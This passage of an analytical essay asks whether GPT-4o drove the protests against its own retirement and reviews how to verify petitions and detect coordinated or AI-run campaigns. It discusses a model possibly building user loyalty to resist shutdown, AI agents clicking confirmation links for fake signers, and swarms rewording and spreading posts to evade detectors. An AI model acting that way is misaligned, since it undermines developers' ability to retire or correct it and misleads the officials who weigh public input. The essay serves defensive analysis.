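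The evidence is weakest for the link between these personas and #keep4o, because Lopez doesn't show that the same people were involved in both. Lopez was surprised to find that romantic and sexual roleplay did not predict who developed a spiral persona, whereas attachment to a companion was the most common theme Lai found in the #keep4o posts. Lopez also saw spiral activity decline in August, just as the campaign was gaining momentum. The accounts Lopez studied were mostly on Reddit and the posts Lai and Wu studied were all on X, so matching them would take some work, but a researcher could at least look for seeds and typical spiral phrases in the #keep4o posts.

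### Did GPT-4o campaign for itself?

People who agree on these facts still disagree about GPT-4o's part in the protests. Some say the model resisted its shutdown and won, which suggests it pursued a strategy across many separate conversations. The more common view is probably that OpenAI made a model that flattered people, people liked it, and they protested when it disappeared. A possibility between these is that the model helped with appeals in some conversations, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, and not in others, with no plan connecting them.

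The order of events makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o drove the August 2025 protests as a strategy. Most users learned of the removal after the model had disappeared from their menu. It couldn't urge them to protest or write their letters unless they were among the minority who still had access, for example through the API. Any influence it had on the others must have come earlier, through the attachment they had formed over months of use. A model could in principle build loyalty in advance in case it ever needed defenders, but this would look exactly like a model that is nice to people because its training rewarded that.

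In early 2026, by contrast, users had fifteen days in which they could tell GPT-4o that OpenAI was about to retire it and ask what to do, so that period is the better place to look for the model's influence. The protesters lost that round, and the protest that succeeded was the one in which the model had the least opportunity to help. The loss doesn't prove that GPT-4o stayed out of the 2026 protest, since OpenAI had replacements ready by then and may have been determined to go ahead regardless.

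Showing that GPT-4o had a strategy would require evidence that it raised its retirement with users who hadn't mentioned it and pushed in the same direction across many unrelated conversations. Evidence that it helped users who asked wouldn't be enough. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases using the public posts, but they could learn more by replaying saved conversations with and without the retirement notice.

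Some people think the dispute over intent misses the point, because GPT-4o has already shown that a chatbot's users can become loyal enough to make a company reverse a decision. A later model could exploit that loyalty deliberately. It could also copy the episode without any aim of its own, since the story of how users saved GPT-4o is all over the internet and will be in training data. Or a person could train a flattering model specifically to gain supporters to call on. These are good reasons to take the episode seriously, but the reversal in August 2025 was partly due to OpenAI's situation. The company had removed a popular product overnight and could restore it for paying customers with little disruption to its plans. A regulator that had ordered a shutdown for safety reasons would presumably be harder to sway.

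### How protest could keep models running without any intent

Even if no model ever tries to survive, protests could still change which models stay in service, because developers would tend to keep the ones whose retirement people protest.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A developer releases ten models a year and normally runs each for twelve months. Two of the ten inspire so much devotion that protests win them another six months. The number of models of each kind in service at any time is proportional to how many the developer releases multiplied by how long each one lasts, so the share of protest-provoking models is

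$$\frac{2 \times 18}{2 \times 18 + 8 \times 12} = \frac{36}{132} \approx 27\%$$

The developer made only 20% of its models that way, and no human or machine intended the difference. GPT-4o's own reprieve was about this long. By Wu's count, it spent 641 days in ChatGPT from release to retirement, including 190 after it stopped being the default.

The effect would grow if newer models resembled the ones people had defended, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so those models may have some of the traits that led people to protest GPT-4o's retirement.

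This differs from natural selection because models don't reproduce with small random errors and developers choose their traits on purpose, but deliberate choice is also a form of selection, as in dog breeding. A more serious objection is that developers also select in the opposite direction. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The effect of protest is also hard to separate from that of popularity, since a company has commercial reasons to keep a well-liked product even if nobody complains. The selection pressure is plausible, but with only one clear reprieve on record, nobody knows how strong it is.

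If several models in a row survived because of their fans, that would not by itself show that the models had learned to defend themselves. Selection could produce the same record even if the models had no interest in the outcome.

### Anger at other changes to chatbots

To judge how suspicious to be of a protest, a developer needs to know how often people get this angry without an AI directing them. Several earlier and later cases help, although none involves exactly the same kind of decision.

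In February 2023, the companion app Replika restricted erotic roleplay after regulators raised concerns about minors. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that users described their companions as gone, or as replaced by somebody colder. Replika later gave some long-standing users limited access to earlier models, much as OpenAI did two and a half years later. The chatbots of early 2023 could hardly have planned a campaign, so the episode is good evidence that grief, anger and a partial retreat by the company can all happen without one. Lai, citing earlier research by Jaime Banks, describes how some users spoke of a death when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down completely.

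In China, the government forced the change. Rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 ban services that encourage emotional dependence, and on the same day ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended their companion features. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) includes an interview with a woman who had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her former boyfriend. She joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to a sister app and paid for a replacement on another platform. The article is based on interviews and has no figures for how many people protested. Public protest is riskier in China than in the United States, so a quiet reaction there wouldn't show that people didn't mind.

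In November 2026, users of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek protested new limits on its free app, although the company had not retired a model. To reduce the load on its servers, DeepSeek stopped users of the app from continuing conversations that had been idle for about a week and locked them out once they reached a daily limit. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* cites a count of more than 6,360 negative reviews among roughly 13,000 on Xiaomi's app store. A hashtag about the limits trended for two days. One reviewer wrote "Give me back my husband" five times in a row, which a filter might mistake for automated posting. Other users, many of them programmers, defended the limits and complained about having to subsidise romantic roleplay. One would expect this kind of public split when people with different interests argue for themselves, although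 a clever campaign could fake it.

Studies of Reddit posts come closest to measuring these protests. Landes, citing the Harvard Gazette, reports a study of 54,861 posts in Replika and ChatGPT communities before and after major model changes. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 communities about AI systems. They used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative and compared equal periods before and after each release. The model's labels matched the majority human label fairly well on a sample of 150 posts.

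| Event | Change in the share of negative posts (percentage points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Major change in Replika | +25 (from 13% to 38%) | Landes |
| DeepSeek R1 released | +16.0 | Rahimzadeh and colleagues |
| Major change in ChatGPT | +13 (from 20% to 33%) | Landes |
| GPT-5 released, GPT-4o removed | +10.3 | Rahimzadeh and colleagues |
| Grok 3 released | +8.0 | Rahimzadeh and colleagues |
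| Claude 4 released | −10.5 | Rahimzadeh and colleagues |

The two studies used different communities and measures, so small differences between them mean little. In the larger study, the release of DeepSeek R1 caused the biggest rise in negative posts, bigger than the release that replaced GPT-4o. This was mainly because so many new users ran into errors and outages, and the number of relevant posts rose from 119 to 2,253. Few of these users can have been attached to a model they had barely been able to use. Complaints fell when Claude 4 arrived together with wider access to a popular coding tool, which shows that change alone doesn't make people angry. Some of the anger at OpenAI also subsided after GPT-5.1 came out.

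Users of companion chatbots complain between releases too. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models were about a personality that seemed to drift although the version had not changed. But in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, users in happy relationships with their chatbots tolerated memory lapses and being called by the wrong name.

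All of these cases are an imperfect baseline because some of the models may have influenced the people who complained. Landes reports a warning from University of Surrey researchers about companion chatbots that tell users they miss them or ask them not to leave. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they could not reliably identify posts written by AI. The cases show that loud opposition is common without an AI-directed campaign, but not how common it would be if chatbots had no influence on their users. For companion apps, that question may not even make sense.

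The baseline also leaves out retirements that nobody noticed, because researchers and journalists write about the ones that draw protest. OpenAI retired o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but no comparable movement is named after o4-mini. So loud opposition is ordinary when a company takes away something people are attached to or rely on, and its loudness is better evidence of that attachment than of who organised it.

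To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that loud protests follow nine in ten retirements of well-loved models when no AI directs them, and all of them when one does. The protest is then only about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely under AI direction as without it. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the protest should barely change anyone's mind. A developer who had put the chance of an AI-directed campaign at 5% before the protest should raise it to about 5.5%. An equally loud protest would be much stranger if hardly anyone had used the model, or if the protest began before anyone outside the company had heard about the retirement.

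## Checking that the senders are real and sent the message

A developer that receives a petition with 80,000 names, and complaints forwarded by four legislators' offices, can find out without much time or money how many of those people really signed or called. Most experience with such checks comes from government agencies, which sometimes receive thousands of fake comments when they ask the public about proposed rules. Their cases mostly concern vaping, pensions and power plants, but the same checks work on opposition to a shutdown.

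### Checking the total

A reported comment count can be wrong even if no one has faked a name. In 2026, the New York Times and other outlets reported that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had received 500,000 comments on a proposed rule for federal grants, but OMB had posted only about 50,000. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding newsletter, 2026) argues that the other 450,000 almost certainly don't exist.

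Regulations.gov, the website that collects comments for federal agencies, has a box where anyone who attaches a file can state how many people it represents. The site adds that number to the public total. The newsletter tested this on an unrelated proposal with 310 comments by uploading one comment that claimed to represent 999,999 people. The next day the site showed more than a million comments received and 301 posted. The test proves that one person can inflate a total this way, but not that anyone inflated OMB's total.

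The box also has an honest use, since a group with an 80,000-name petition can upload it once instead of sending 80,000 separate emails. One reader of the newsletter, who had examined every attachment submitted from 2005 to 2020 as representing more than 99 comments, replied that established organisations had not inflated their numbers. The reader suggested allowing bulk uploads only from registered organisations. The developer should ask for the list of names, because nobody can check the number without it.

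### Connections and form data

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to restrict smoking and youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses and threw out 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the data in these responses didn't fit the path a person filling in the form by hand would have followed. It gives no example, but if a form skips question 12 for anyone who answers "no" to question 11, a response with "no" to 11 and an answer to 12 probably came from a program that sent data straight to the server.

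Many of the responses to the UK government's 2023 consultation *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Investigators can only look for this pattern if the site receiving the responses kept the addresses. Officials added IP addresses to the consultation's privacy notice on October 16, four days after it opened. If a petition site never stored its signers' IP addresses, the developer can't recover them later.

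The bots changed the result. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode in *Tobacco Control*, as UA.News' *AI bots submitted 76% of responses on UK vape ban* reported. Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026), which quotes their paper, reports that 90,833 of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and that the same number claimed to have heard about the consultation on social media. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

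If all 27,921 valid respondents answered that question, about 22,200 of them were in favour. Support in the unfiltered data would then have been

$$\frac{22{,}200}{27{,}921 + 90{,}833} \approx 19\%$$

If some of them skipped the question, the unfiltered figure would have been even lower. A minister who read only the raw totals would have concluded that the public opposed the restrictions by about four to one, even though the real respondents supported them by about the same margin. Neither figure is a poll of the country, because people chose whether to respond.

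Despite their headlines, Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* give no evidence that a language model was involved. The government wrote only of "automated programmes", and the bot responses consisted entirely of ticked boxes, which a short script can produce. The case is good evidence that automation can swamp a consultation, but it doesn't show what language models do. Maani and Gilmore couldn't establish who ran the campaign, and Maani warned that later ones may be harder to spot.

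That warning seems right, because whoever ran this campaign was careless. Neither check would find much if a slower campaign sent its responses through thousands of rented home connections and filled in the real form page by page. IP clustering also produces false alarms. A university, a large employer or a mobile network can put thousands of real people behind one IP address, and a developer's most devoted users may well include a whole office that built its work on the model. Clusters of postal addresses have the same weakness, since three hundred signers at one address might be invented or might live in a student hall.

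### Templates and daily counts

Software can detect letters based on a template by comparing their texts. Identical letters are easy to find once the names are removed. To find near-copies, the software can split each letter into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divide the number of different runs that two letters share by the number that appear in either. If each letter has 100 different runs and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, far higher than two people would reach by chance. A campaign can evade this check by using a language model to rewrite each letter from scratch.

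Finding a template is weak evidence about whether the senders are real. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26% of individuals' responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from a template that an industry campaign had provided. The campaign may have misled the government about who was behind it, but vape users who pasted in its text were still real senders. Maani and Gilmore report that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to the UK government's consultation on plain packaging for cigarettes came from campaigns, and that tobacco companies had used mass recruitment and postcards to get responses to earlier consultations.

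A recent American case shows other signs to look for. On March 30, 2026, the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to make it easier for 401(k) workplace retirement plans to offer investments such as private equity and cryptocurrency. The department received over 47,000 comments. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch* reports that Bloomberg found close to 12,000 of them, all in favour, followed one of five templates. Apart from the names, the copies of each template were identical down to the line breaks. None included an email address, a city and state, or a signature.

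The comments arrived between April 29 and May 5, in what The Daily Beast describes as nearly identical daily tallies, and then stopped. That is about 1,700 a day for seven days, including a weekend. People responding to a news story or a campaign email tend to do so in a burst that tails off, so a steady daily count suggests that someone was uploading the comments in batches. A genuine campaign could produce the same pattern, for example if a trade union collected 12,000 signed postcards at its meetings and a clerk typed in 1,700 a day. The missing contact details are more suspicious, because a real organisation would normally want the agency to be able to verify its supporters.

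The opponents used templates too. In *U.S. DOL’s 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026), Gibson Dunn, a law firm that favours the rule, counts about 43,000 form comments, around 31,000 opposing the rule and 12,000 supporting it, and notes that the largest single set came from opponents. That count is hard to reconcile with The New Republic's description, in which almost all of the 30,000 opposing comments were worded differently. Both could be partly right if many opponents edited a template before sending it. The opposing comments also arrived throughout the nine-week comment period, and nearly all included contact details.

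If an official had rejected every comment that matched a template, this docket would have lost about 31,000 opposing comments along with the suspicious ones. Opponents were already in the majority and would have stayed there if only the suspicious comments had been removed. If those comments were fake, they made a minority position look much more widely held. They also had little bearing on the arguments, because an official can still judge the longer comments on their merits. Gibson Dunn counts 222 comments of 500 words or more, 121 in favour and 101 against. The Labor Department told Bloomberg that it focuses on the substance of comments, not on who or how many people sent them.

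Accusations of fakery can also be wrong, or at least premature. An opinion piece in The Critic describes a Politico newsletter's claims that bots had interfered in a European Commission consultation on vape taxes. One commentator in the newsletter suggested that the Commission disregard the results. Journalists at Clearing The Air, a harm reduction website, had already spent weeks analysing the public responses with language models, and they published their research within hours of the claims. They had found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. The opinion piece treats the claims as debunked. That goes slightly too far, since a campaign that wrote its responses with a language model and submitted them gradually would also avoid repetition and surges. Still, people who want to throw out a whole consultation should have stronger evidence than their dislike of the result.

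### Checking names against records

An official can look up each sender in an electoral register or a database of postal addresses. This finds invented people if the database is reasonably complete. It will also flag real people who have moved, can't vote or are too young to be on the register, and many users of a chat model are probably all three.

Checking names against a register can catch invented people but not stolen identities, which are the bigger problem. If someone copies 50,000 names and addresses from a marketing list, they all belong to real people. Ohio seems to have both problems. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes comments on energy projects submitted in the names of people who didn't authorise them or don't exist.

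The largest known case is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments it received were fake, including many from a campaign for the broadband industry, as The Contrarian recounts. The New York attorney general reached the 18 million figure after a long investigation. This was years before chatbots could have written the comments, so a huge number of fake messages is not in itself a sign that an AI was involved.

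### Asking the senders

Only the senders can say whether they sent a message, and the easiest way to ask them is an automatic email. New Mexico's environment department introduced such an email while considering air quality permits for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre. Residents of three cities had said their names appeared on letters supporting the permits after canvassers for the project approached them, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*. The department had heard of about 42 possibly fraudulent comments, some in the names of public officials, among more than 17,500. The state's attorney general opened an investigation. When a comment includes an email address, the department now sends that address a message that lets its owner confirm the comment or report that they didn't authorise it.

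The 42 comments are about 0.24% of the 17,500, but they were counted from complaints, not by checking every comment. Few people search a permit docket for their own name, so based on the complaints alone, the true number of false comments could be 42 or several thousand.

A confirmation email works well when someone has used a real person's email address, because the victim gets the message. It doesn't work if the canvasser leaves the address blank or makes one up. It also fails against an AI agent that controls the inboxes, since an agent with forty of them can click forty confirmation links in a few seconds. Whoever runs the check must also decide whether to count comments whose senders don't reply. Counting them will leave most false comments in, while excluding them will remove many real people whose confirmation email went to a spam folder.

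A legislator's office can check a phone call by calling the number back. If software made the call appear to come from somebody else's number, the callback reaches that person, who can say they didn't make the call. A callback doesn't help if the campaign controls the number, because an AI voice can answer the phone. The office can partly get around this by finding the constituent's number in its own records or a public directory. Checks on email and post are also much stronger if they reach the sender through a channel that the campaign didn't supply.

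The retirement-plan comments came without contact details, so Bloomberg's reporters looked for people with unusual names whom they could identify in public records. Some said they had never commented, including a retired professor who said the views in his comment weren't his. The reporters also found that at least two of the supposed supporters were dead. One had died about five months before the comment in her name arrived, and a nationwide search of records found no one else with that name. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports that three members of Congress then asked the attorney general and the FBI to investigate.

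This is strong evidence that somebody misused real identities. It doesn't show how many of the 12,000 comments were false, because the reporters chose people who were easy to trace. A developer who wants to estimate the share of false comments has to choose the names at random.

### What a recontact check can and cannot measure

A recontact check means asking a sample of named senders whether they sent the message. Suppose the developer draws 200 names at random from the petition and writes to all of them. Of the 120 who reply, 12 say they never signed.

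The obvious conclusion is that 10% of the signatures are false, because 12 is 10% of 120. But 80 people didn't reply. If all of them really signed, the false signatures in the sample number 12 out of 200, or 6%. If none of them did, the number is 12 + 80 = 92, or 46%. For a sample of *n* people with *r* replies and *d* denials, the true share in the sample lies somewhere in the range

$$\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; \text{share of false signatures} \;\le\; \frac{d + (n - r)}{n}$$

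On a petition of 80,000 names, that is between 4,800 and 36,800 false signatures, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling error matters less than one might expect. If the people who didn't reply were like those who did, the 95% margin of error would put the share of false signatures between about 6% and 17%.

A larger sample wouldn't help much, because the width of the range depends only on the share of people who don't reply. With 2,000 names and the same 60% reply rate, the range would still run from 6% to 46%. It is better to spend the money on reaching the people who didn't answer. If the developer reaches 60 of the remaining 80 by phone or post, and 18 of those 60 deny signing, the range narrows to between 15% and 25%.

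| | After the first attempt | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Senders contacted | 200 | 200 |
| Replies | 120 | 180 |
| Denials | 12 | 30 |
| Denials as a share of replies | 10% | 17% |
| Lowest possible share of false signatures in the sample | 6% | 15% |
| Highest possible share of false signatures in the sample | 46% | 25% |

In this example, the original 10% was too low. The same is likely in real cases, because invented and dead people don't answer letters. The figure can also be too high if people whose names were used without permission are angry enough to reply at once, while genuine signers don't bother.

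These calculations assume the answers are true. Some people forget what they signed, especially if they sign petitions every week, and some may deny it because a stranger from the company is asking. False confirmations are more dangerous, because an AI system that controls the email address on a fake signature can reply "yes". If 40 of the 108 confirmations came from software, even the 46% would be too low. That is another reason to use contact details from an independent source for at least part of the sample.

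The patterns in how the names arrived can also help the developer choose whom to recontact. If 10,000 of the petition's 80,000 names came in at a steady rate over one week and without addresses, a random sample of 200 would include only about 25 of them. The developer would learn more from separate samples of that batch and the other 70,000. If most of the batch turns out to be false and nearly all the rest genuine, the developer can remove the batch and still take the remaining signatures seriously.

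### Credentials that prove someone is a person

All of these checks happen after the messages arrive, whereas a proof-of-person credential is issued beforehand. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them one digital token. When the holder signs a petition, the site verifies the token and accepts it only once. With suitable cryptography, the site can do this without learning the signer's name, which protects people who would rather not tell an AI company that they are attached to its model.

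Requiring a personhood credential would stop one AI from signing as forty people, which none of the other checks does reliably. It wouldn't stop people from selling or lending their credentials, or from letting an AI agent sign petitions for them. The issuer can also make mistakes or give out credentials corruptly. The site must have required the credential from the start, so this check can't help a developer facing a petition that already has 80,000 names collected without it.

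Requiring a credential would also exclude some genuine signatures, because people without the right documents couldn't sign and others wouldn't bother. IBTimes UK makes the same point about public consultations, where tougher checks could discourage real respondents. Users who are ill, isolated or very young may be the least able to get a credential, and they could also be the people the model's retirement affects most.

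### Real senders whose words someone changed

A letter may misstate what its sender thinks even if the sender is real, pressed "send" and later confirms doing so. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to ask for help getting the state's attorney general to drop his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The group's website offered to write a personal letter to the attorney general based on whatever the visitor typed in.

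An archival film producer who opposed the merger tried the tool and described the result in The Contrarian. She typed 14 words thanking the attorney general for working to block the merger. The tool emailed her a draft, signed with her name and postcode, that urged him to drop his opposition. The draft, which she didn't send, also included a memory of struggling to find work that she had never mentioned.

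The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded the company that supplies the software. He called the letters AI-assisted and pointed out that people can review them before sending. He later objected that she had knowingly given an advocacy campaign a contrary answer to see what would happen, and she accepts that she did. In a follow-up in The Contrarian, she reports that he conceded her test had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards against invented details. When she checked again, the survey was closed.

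A single test by an opponent can't show how often this happened, or whether anyone sent a letter that said the opposite of what they believed. Most people would probably notice if a letter argued against their own view, but they are less likely to notice or fix an invented hardship in a letter whose conclusion they share. An official might find that hardship the most persuasive part. The follow-up also includes a Knoxville resident's account of the group's earlier campaign for surveillance cameras. The resident said that the site sent a letter to the county commission in the visitor's name if the visitor's answers supported the cameras, and apparently offered no letter to anyone else. Every sender in such a campaign is real and might agree with the letter, but the site has filtered out everyone who disagrees.

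A recontact check should therefore ask more than "Did you send this?" The caller should show people the full text and ask whether they read it before it went out, whether the facts about them are true, and whether it gives their opinion. If the tool stored what its users typed, comparing that with the letters would be better still. Suppose the 108 people who confirmed their signatures had each also sent a letter, and 30 of them said their letter described a hardship they never had. The developer should still count all 108 as opponents if they agree with their letters' conclusion, but it shouldn't treat the 30 stories as evidence of what the retirement would do to people.

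### Real people whom an AI persuaded

Maria would pass all these checks even if the model had urged her to write. She would click the confirmation link, and if a caller read the letter back to her, she would say it was what she thought.

If a model talked 20,000 of its users into signing the petition, a perfect recontact check that everyone answered might find no false signatures. The developer could then rule out invented signers, but the model might still have started the protest. A caller could ask people what first gave them the idea of signing, and some would say the model suggested it. Others, after discussing the retirement with the model every evening for weeks, may not remember whether they or the model brought up the petition.

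## Detecting coordination between accounts

An AI agent that runs forty accounts can give each one its own inbox, so every account passes a confirmation check. The accounts may look suspicious only when someone compares them, for example because they all share the same obscure links. Researchers make this comparison with a co-action network, a graph that connects accounts that share the same content or act at the same moments more often than expected by chance. They can't tell from the graph why the accounts act alike.

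### Building a co-action network

The standard method comes from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), in which Pacheco and colleagues studied influence campaigns around US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrencies. The investigator first chooses a trace, which is a recorded behaviour that accounts can have in common, such as the links they share, their hashtags, the posts they repost or the minutes at which they post. The choice matters a lot because if forty accounts promote the same petition in different words, an investigator who compares links will find them, but one who compares wording probably won't.

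Each account then becomes a list of numbers, one for every link in the data. Rare links should count for more, because two accounts that share an obscure blog post are more likely to have something to do with each other than two that share a front-page story. The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from text search:

$$w_{a,i} = f_{a,i} \times \ln\frac{N}{n_i}$$

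Here *f* is how many times account *a* shared link *i*, *N* is the number of accounts, and *n* is how many of them shared that link. A link that everybody shared gets a weight of zero. The investigator then measures how similar two accounts are with the cosine of their two lists:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i w_{a,i}\,w_{b,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{a,i}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_{b,i}^2}}$$

The result is 0 for accounts with no links in common and 1 for accounts that share the same links in the same proportions.

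Suppose that half of 10,000 accounts shared the developer's retirement notice, which gives it a weight of 0.69, and only ten shared a particular blog post, which gives it a weight of 6.9. Two of the accounts each shared three links: the notice, one link with ten sharers and one with a hundred. If they have only the notice in common, their similarity is 0.007. If they also have the blog post in common, it is 0.69. Without the weights, the similarities would be 0.33 and 0.67, so anyone who had posted the notice would look somewhat suspicious.

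The investigator keeps the most similar pairs, draws a line between the accounts in each pair, and looks for clusters. Somebody then has to read what the accounts in each cluster posted. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the similarity cutoff. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses data on the 2019 UK general election in which earlier researchers had kept the accounts connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. A rule like this keeps some pairs whether or not anyone coordinated. For 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs, it keeps about 500,000.

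### How much overlap chance can explain

It is better to ask how often unconnected accounts would be this similar by chance. Pacheco and colleagues left that comparison for future work, but a simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally popular links and each account shares 20 of them at random. Two accounts will then have 0.4 links in common on average, and the probability that they have exactly *k* in common is

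$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{980}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}}$$

| Links in common | Probability for one pair | Expected pairs among 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 in 1,000 | 290,000 |
| 6 | 9 in 10 million | 45 |
| 7 | 3 in 100 million | 1.3 |
| 8 | 6 in 10 billion | 0.03 |

Six links in common is weak evidence here, because the software compares every pair of accounts and chance alone produces about 45 pairs with exactly six. It would be striking if the investigator had suspected those two accounts beforehand. A pair with eight is much better evidence, because chance would produce such a pair in only about one of every 35 datasets of this size. The top 1% rule would do badly here, since it would include pairs with only two links in common.

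This calculation assumes that all links are equally popular and that accounts choose them independently, but neither is true of a protest. Suppose ten links about the retirement (the notice, the petition, the main news stories) are so popular that every account shares five of them, picked at random, and takes its other 15 from the remaining 990. Even without coordination, about 150,000 pairs would share exactly six links and about 450 would share exactly eight. TF-IDF helps because it gives popular links less weight. The investigator can also calculate the chance level more realistically by repeatedly shuffling links between accounts while preserving each link's popularity and each account's activity.

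A shared call to action is a different problem. If a fan group posts a list of eight links and 300 members share them all, those members form 44,850 pairs with at least eight links in common. Shuffling will correctly rule out chance as the explanation for these pairs, because the members did coordinate, though they did it openly.

### Why AI agents weaken the method

A lot of coordination is still crude enough for these methods to find. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that published 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026, and it looks only for identical or nearly identical text. A developer should therefore run the simple checks first, as with letter templates.

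Older campaigns repeated themselves because a person had to write every new version of a message or script every new posting schedule. Detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. AI swarms can avoid that similarity, according to a paper by Schroeder and colleagues that later appeared in *Science*. The agents can pursue a common goal while each keeps its own persona and memory, uses its own slang and posts at its own hours. They can also see which posts get a response and change their approach during the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect that operators will eventually train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

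*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites recent studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted the intervals between their posts and changed their language to sound like genuine communities. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and predicts that people working with AI will be the more immediate problem.

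A crowd of AI agents may also look human in aggregate. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) studied Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Across more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, it found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. People may have been behind some of the accounts, which would make the resemblance less surprising. Still, a developer shouldn't conclude that a protest is human because its activity statistically resembles that of a human community.

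### The TeleTwin test

Measuring how well a detector works requires knowing which accounts really belong to a campaign, and platforms rarely reveal this. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) gets around the problem by adding invented campaigns to real data. The real data are 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which are feeds that owners broadcast to subscribers. The channels covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025.

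Antonakaki and Ioannidis then had a language model write the posts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most of the campaigns, it also promoted a fictional story four times a day. They never posted any of this on Telegram.

The study covered 20 kinds of campaign, each generated three times. In some, all the channels posted the same text. In others, each channel paraphrased the text or restated it in its own voice, or half the channels wrote in Russian. The channels posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. The study then tested how well five detectors could separate the invented channels from the real ones.

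The table reports AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Where it did well | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Paraphrased posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no use |
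| Posts in the same two-minute slots | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording within six hours | Paraphrased stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories: 0.74–0.80; only five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can easily evade the text, link and timing detectors by having the model reword each post, leaving out the link and spreading the posts out. A detector that compares meaning works much better. It turns each post into a set of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those that were half in Russian.

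The quiet campaigns are more worrying than their AUC suggests. At most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that resembled each other, often because they relayed the same news agencies or state media. A quiet campaign can still post a lot. Forty accounts that each post once a day for the six weeks before a retirement would publish 1,680 posts.

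Part of the difficulty is that busy accounts will have many similar posts just because they post so much. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matching posts by the two channels' volume:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

Here *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts, and the two *n*s are how many original posts each channel published. In early tests without this correction, large news channels ranked above the campaign. An uncorrected detector applied to a shutdown protest might likewise just pick out the most active protesters.

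### When everyone writes with the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the ordinary channels. They expected this to be a harder test, but all the detectors failed outright. The detector that compares meaning had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. The ordinary channels already looked coordinated because they used the same model and reacted to the same news. Their median similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels.

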